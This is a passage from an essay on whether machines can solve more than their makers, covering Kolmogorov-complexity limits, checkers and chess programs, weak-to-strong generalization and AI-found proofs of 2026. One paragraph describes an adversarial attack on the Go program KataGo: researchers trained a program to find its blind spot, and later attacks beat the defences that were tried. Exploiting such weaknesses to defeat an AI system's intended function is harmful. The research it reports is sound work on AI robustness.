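Smith proves that, in the long run, this solver scores at least as well on every test of this kind as any rival whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. By his ranking, no such rival is more intelligent. The solver still isn't perfect. For example, a tester could ask for a guess at one coin toss, then at two, then at three, and give a point only when the whole guess is right. No solver, including any rival, could have an expected total above 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1.

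The solver's code is short enough to write out in full in an ordinary programming language. A maker who could only copy it without mistakes could therefore build something that will eventually match solvers the maker couldn't understand, let alone design.

The waiting time is again the problem, because it grows exponentially with the length of the rival's code. Smith estimates that the biological blueprint for human intelligence takes 2.4 million or 32 million bits, depending on which parts of our DNA matter, and that either figure could be wrong by a factor of three. If a program of 2.4 million bits could learn as well as a person, the solver might have to try 2^2,400,000^ programs before reaching it, a number with more than 700,000 digits. Smith calls the obvious versions of his solver useless in practice, and the solver's range is tiny under any time limit people care about.

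### Whether the cost could come down

Trevisan asks whether the exponential dependence on program length could become polynomial, so that running time would grow only as a fixed power of the length. This is doubtful because it would imply that P equals NP. If a problem has a solution *n* bits long, a program only slightly longer than *n* bits can solve it by printing that solution, and such a search would find this program quickly, whatever the problem.

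Smith gives another reason, based on secret codes. An *N*-bit key is in effect an *N*-bit description of a program that decodes messages. If a universal search could find the best program of a given length without trying most of the candidates, it could find keys the same way. Cryptographers conjecture that breaking a well-designed cipher takes about 2^N^ steps, and if they are right, the exponential cost is unavoidable in the worst case.

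We should be a little less sure of such conjectures since October, because many results about the difficulty of problems also rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the new algorithm doesn't speed up some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Computational Complexity explains that translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same may well be true of code-breaking.

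Worst cases also matter less when the maker already knows something about the problem. A programmer who wants a chess program starts from what people already know about chess and search algorithms. This takes far less time than searching through all programs, but a simple maker doesn't have that knowledge to start from.

### A limit on closed makers

The best argument for a ceiling from information theory makes von Neumann's point about instructions exact. Consider a maker that is *closed*, meaning that nothing enters it once it has started, and *deterministic*, meaning that it never relies on chance. Anyone with a description of this maker can find out what it builds by simulating it. The maker's description, together with the order to simulate it, therefore also describes the artefact. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description,

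$$K(\text{artefact}) \le K(\text{maker}) + c$$

where *c* is the length of the order to simulate, which is the same for every maker. If the maker builds many artefacts, we also have to specify which one we mean. This adds little, since picking out any one of the first billion takes about 30 bits.

So a closed, deterministic maker cannot build anything whose shortest description is much longer than its own. For some problems, this also limits range. For example, if a maker's shortest description is 1,000 bits, nothing it builds can print a string whose shortest description is at least a million bits.

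A theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in the early 1970s extends the limit to proofs. If the maker's shortest description is a million bits long, and it and all its artefacts prove only true statements, then none of them can prove that a particular string has no description shorter than two million bits.

If one of the maker's machines could prove that a particular string has no description shorter than two million bits, we could write a program that simulates the maker and its machines, waits for the first such proof and prints the string it is about. This program would need the maker's million bits and perhaps a few thousand more, so it would be a description of the string much shorter than two million bits, and the proved statement would be false. Machines that prove only true statements therefore can't prove this about any string, even though it is true of almost every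 string of three million bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings.

A maker that built every possible machine would build some that start from additional true axioms and prove much more than it can. But it would also build others that start from false axioms, and it would lack the information needed to tell them apart.

For these problems, the artefact's limit depends on the length of the maker's description, not on the maker's own ability. A maker with a million-bit description might be unable to prove anything and still build a machine that proves a great deal. So even where Chaitin's theorem applies, it doesn't establish the ceiling claim.

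For most other problems, the length of a description has little to do with range. The method of long multiplication fits on a page and solves infinitely many problems. Smith's solver is also short, and by his estimate the blueprint of human intelligence is smaller than some programs that one person has written. Even the shortest description of a list of a billion random digits is enormous, but the list solves almost nothing.

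An answer can also look far more complicated than it is. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enormous, but now that we know a proof exists, we can briefly describe one as "the shortest valid proof, or the first alphabetically if several are equally short". A program could find it by generating every possible text in order of length and having Lean check each one. The program would need only the rules of Lean, a statement of the hypothesis and an impractical amount of time.

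### What enters from outside

Like Ashby's measure in bits, Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count the work of getting from a question to its answer, which matters a great deal when time is limited. Programmers have worked out the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results in tables that fill many terabytes. A short program can generate all the tables from the rules, so they have low Kolmogorov complexity. But a machine with the tables can answer instantly, while a machine with only the rules might take months. Suppose a closed maker spends those months building a machine that has the tables. Under a limit of one second per problem, that machine has a greater range than its maker, and the inequality still holds.

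Real makers are not closed either, since they can use outside randomness such as coin tosses. If a machine tosses a coin two million times, the chance that the resulting string has a description at least 100 bits shorter than itself is less than one in 10^30^. The machine can therefore be almost certain that no such description exists, even though Chaitin's theorem may prevent it from ever proving this. Here too, accepting a tiny risk of error instead of requiring proof removes a limit.

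To solve problems about the outside world, a machine also needs data. A camera that sends a million bits a second could supply as many bits in one second as the whole description of the maker in the example contains. Many of those bits would be redundant, but some would concern things the maker had never encountered. Once a machine can learn from them, the length of the maker's description no longer limits the length of the machine's.

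## Machines that have solved what their makers could not

Engineers have built machines that learn since the 1950s, and some of these machines learned to do things their builders could not. Such machines are evidence against the claim that nothing can solve more than its maker can. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how much of the solution the makers supplied.

### The checkers program that beat its programmer

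In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a program that had learned to play checkers better than he did after eight to ten hours of play. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that added up features such as how many moves each side had available. Samuel listed 38 features that he thought might matter and made the program treat being ahead in pieces as good, but he did not work out how much weight each feature deserved.

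The program found the weights by playing against a copy of itself. Suppose the formula rated a position as slightly good, but looking several moves ahead showed that the program would lose a piece. Looking ahead was more reliable, so the program adjusted the weights to bring the formula's rating closer to that result. Only one of the two copies learned. When it won, the other adopted its formula, so the learner always had a decent opponent.

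Samuel supplied the rules, the features and the method of learning, and the program learned the weights by playing. He also wanted the program to invent its own features, but in 1967 he wrote that this goal looked as distant as it had in 1959.

Samuel was not a great checkers player, and for a long time his program was not one either. It won a game in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a strong player, but Nealey won the rematch. In 1966, two of the best players in the world won all eight of their games against it. Another program, Chinook, won the world title for people and machines in 1994, and in 2007 its makers proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

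Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Science* in 1960 that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He pointed to machines that learn to play games, and warned that a machine might act so fast that people would notice an error in its instructions too late. Samuel had lost to his own program, but he published a refutation a few months later. He insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when a machine malfunctions. He wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

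Samuel's remark is true if "put in" covers everything that follows from the rules and the learning method. But in that sense he had put in a winning formula without knowing what it was, and he still lost to the program. He and Wiener were also partly arguing about different things. Wiener's thesis was about what machines can do, while Samuel's reply was mostly about whose purposes they serve, and a machine can beat its programmer at checkers without having purposes of its own.

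### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Deep Blue lost its first match with Kasparov by 4–2 in 1996 and won the second by 3½–2½ in 1997. Its makers gave it far more knowledge than Samuel gave his program, including a library of openings that grandmasters had prepared. But they couldn't work out for themselves what it found by examining about 200 million positions a second. That search, combined with the knowledge it got from humans, was enough to beat the best human player.

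AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, learned chess without human knowledge of how to play well. DeepMind gave it the rules, a way to represent the board, a search method and a neural network with random settings. For each position, the network estimated how promising each move was and who would win. The program used these estimates to search ahead, and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the result of the game, which improved later searches. In effect, the network built its own features, as Samuel had hoped his program would.

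DeepMind used the same method for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The table gives AlphaZero's results against the strongest programs its makers could find.

| Game and opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish (2017) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Chess, Stockfish (2018) | 155 | 839 | 6 |
| Shogi, Elmo (2017) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

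Critics complained that the conditions of the first chess match had handicapped Stockfish, for instance by fixing the time for every move at one minute. The longer match in 2018 addressed most of these complaints. AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after about four hours of training. But DeepMind used 5,000 specialized processors to generate the training games, which would have taken a single processor about 20,000 hours.

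AlphaZero is the clearest historical case because it did not copy its play from human games. DeepMind's engineers supplied only the rules, the method and the computing power. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, played to the same standard without having the rules available when it searched ahead.

In a 2023 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were rare in human games and found chess positions to illustrate them. Four grandmasters tried some of the positions, studied AlphaZero's answers and then tried new ones. All four improved. The sample was small, but the result suggests that AlphaZero had found something its makers could not have taught a grandmaster, and that people could learn some of it afterwards. The view that machines like this are beyond human understanding therefore goes too far. Kahn's *Chess and Antirealism* takes this view, arguing that AlphaZero's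 analyses are "entirely opaque to humans" and that if the best players would lose to the best programs, there is good reason to think those players do not understand how to make winning moves.

Even within a single game, a program that beats the best humans can have weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 out of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. He surrounded one of its large groups of stones while distracting it elsewhere, a plan that a human opponent would have noticed. The weakness had been found by a second program, which Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had trained to look for ways to beat KataGo. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, and new attacking programs beat all of them.

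The amateur beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat the amateur. If we treat beating each opponent as a problem, then a program can solve nearly every problem that a champion can and still fail to beat an amateur. KataGo is still strong at Go, but its loss means that a machine can be much better than its makers on average without solving everything they can solve, even in the one area it was built for.

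### Pupils of weaker teachers

AlphaZero had no teacher, but a machine that learns only by copying others can also end up better than they are. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next move in chess games that people had played on the website Lichess, leaving out every player rated above some limit. The networks got no reward for winning. Those trained only on players rated up to 1,000, or up to 1,300, played at a level of about 1,500. By the usual formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should take about 95% of the points in their games.

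If 40 out of 100 players find the best move in a position and the other 60 split evenly among six different mistakes, a network that copied the players in proportion would play the best move 40% of the time, while one that always chose the most popular move would play it every time. The researchers achieved this effect by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a network favours its most likely options.

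This works only if the players make different mistakes. If 45 of the 100 players make the same mistake, the network will make it every time. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in its training games.

Here the extra ability came from the players as a group. A machine can outperform all its teachers by averaging out their errors, but averaging alone will not produce a move that none of them would have played. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), by Natalie Abreu and colleagues, describes two other ways a machine can surpass its teachers. It can follow whichever teacher knows most about the question, or it can combine what different teachers know to answer a question that none of them could, which is the way most like research.

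Collin Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a teacher that was plainly inferior to its pupil. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a small language model labelled the answers to a set of questions, and the researchers trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result by

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{pupil's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

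where the ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the pupil scores 75%, the pupil has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers trained it to favor its own confident answers over the teacher's. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, student models recovered only about 10%.

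This is weaker evidence against the ceiling than it looks, because GPT-4 had already learned most of what it needed from reading, and GPT-2's labels mainly indicated which task to do. GPT-2 also had no part in building GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show an artefact surpassing its maker. It does suggest that someone can direct a machine to do a task that it does better than they do. A pupil gains nothing if it copies every mistake its teacher makes, and Moses Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024, for a simplified kind of model, that the pupil's improvement on its teacher is at least as large as the amount by which it disagrees with the teacher's labels.

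### Problems that nobody had solved

A chess program beats its makers at a game people already play well. Solving an open problem is a harder test, because no one has solved it before and the machine has no example to copy.

Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics. They include a proof of the *unique games conjecture*, which is about how hard it is even to approximate the answers to certain problems, and a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers. The AI solved under 10% of the problems it tried, so it tried more than 3,700. People had not solved the remaining problems either, so the AI's failures do not show that it is behind people.

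The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month is the best example of a machine working alone. According to *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic's model found the core algorithm in 14 million tokens of output, about the length of a hundred novels. People contributed to the search indirectly, by building and training the model, posing the conjecture, and producing earlier research, of which the paper cites 92 works. Specialists had had 27 years to refute the hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999.

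OpenAI's model independently found a similar result. When two people make the same discovery at about the same time, historians usually suspect that the necessary ideas were already available. That is likely here too, though the ideas were available to everyone. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity, so people could follow the argument quickly once a machine had found it.

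The algorithm has no practical use, and Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the method that practical programs use.

Other cases from 2026 involved hard labour more than new ideas. The former physicist Matt von Hippel wanted to see a language model do something he knew was hard from trying similar work himself, so he publicly challenged AI companies to do a nine-loop calculation in a simplified theory of particles. Each further loop makes the result more precise and the work much heavier. Researchers knew how to do the calculation in principle. Von Hippel (2026) recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that Claude did it a month after his challenge.

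### Who did what in the Riemann proof

People contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge had planned to work on it since he was a student and had studied whatever he thought it might require. He started from an older proof of a simpler analogue, found a toy setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and steered Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem. The main steps took about six weeks.

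Claude then supplied much of what Alpöge lacked. The proof relies on the advanced theory of *automorphic forms*, highly symmetrical functions that carry information about numbers, and he says he has little mastery of it. The argument repeatedly applies an operation called a theta lift, which turns one automorphic form into another. Alpöge was particularly astonished when Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts to deal with a sum over the numbers up to *X*, which means about a thousand lifts when *X* is a million.

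Claude had much less mathematical guidance in an earlier attempt, in August, which produced an unintended result. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked the model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself before it arrived at a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis. Comparing the two attempts suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, though the model may also have improved in the meantime.

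In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) says that Alpöge literally "discovered" the proof, like someone who finds a book in the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book, and takes it off the shelf. The comparison fits Ashby's view of invention as selection. On that view it does not belittle Alpöge, because finding the right book in such a library is the whole difficulty. Persiflage later agreed with a reader that the wording made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted to not knowing how to judge Alpöge's achievement.

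The mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, because an author can now produce a proof without fully understanding it. Conrad's complaint is useful evidence on whether a maker can build something that solves more than the maker can, because if Alpöge could not follow the whole argument when he published it, he had not supplied the whole argument himself.

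### Where people are still ahead

In nearly all these successes, a machine could check the result. A game has a winner, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods will make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Williams raises the possibility that the ability does not extend much beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could settle the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

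In METR's November tests, the models were weak at judging philosophical arguments and designing evaluations, which fits this pattern. No model had yet mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3 on the standard set-up either.

Exposition is another weak point. A version of the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it so unreadable that he released only the Lean code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI models, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants his profession to put more effort into giving each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". At the end of November, good mathematicians seemed better than machines at finding the right proof, though machines seemed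 to be ahead of people at finding a first one.

That may not last, since a shortened version of the Lean proof appeared within five days. Forecasts in this area have also been poor. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and that skilled forecasters gave AI a 10% chance of solving another of the million-dollar problems by the end of the year.

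Neither people nor machines have solved P versus NP, so people are not ahead of machines on it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". He compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to cooperate on reaching the moon. A commenter replies that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months. The commenter adds that people a few hundred years ago could have said much the same about the best way to stack spheres, which mathematicians eventually settled. Fortnow is an expert on the problem, but he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years.

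### The credit due to data, tools and institutions

People who attribute these results to human civilization have a good deal of evidence. The Riemann proof draws on theory that mathematicians built over decades. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps this theory in fourteen components, and Rubinstein has compiled a census of the published results the proof uses. The Lean code builds on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers wrote, and takes from it the statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and ran several separately written programs to check the proof. Without this work, nobody could have known within a day that the machine had solved the problem.

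All of this is true, and it shows that the machines did not start from nothing, but it does not show that their makers could have done the same. Anthropic's mathematicians could read the same 92 works as the model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If inherited knowledge alone explained the result, the mathematicians would already have had it. AlphaZero is also a problem for this reply, because it used no human games and still surpassed programs built on centuries of them.

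At checkers, chess and Go, and on some open problems in mathematics, machines working under practical time limits have solved problems that their makers could not solve without them. For those kinds of problem, this refutes the version of the ceiling claim that says a machine cannot solve more than its makers can solve unaided.

These cases do not affect maker's credit, and they do not show that any machine can solve everything its makers can. Current language models have far broader abilities than AlphaZero, but they still cannot do everything their makers can, because they have weaknesses like those METR found.

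It is also hard to prove that a problem was beyond people, not just unsolved. Alessandro Masullo has written a 940-page manuscript, without AI, that attempts a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. If he or someone else completes it, that will show that people could have proved the hypothesis given enough years. Claude's advantage on that problem would then be speed, which still matters under any time limit.
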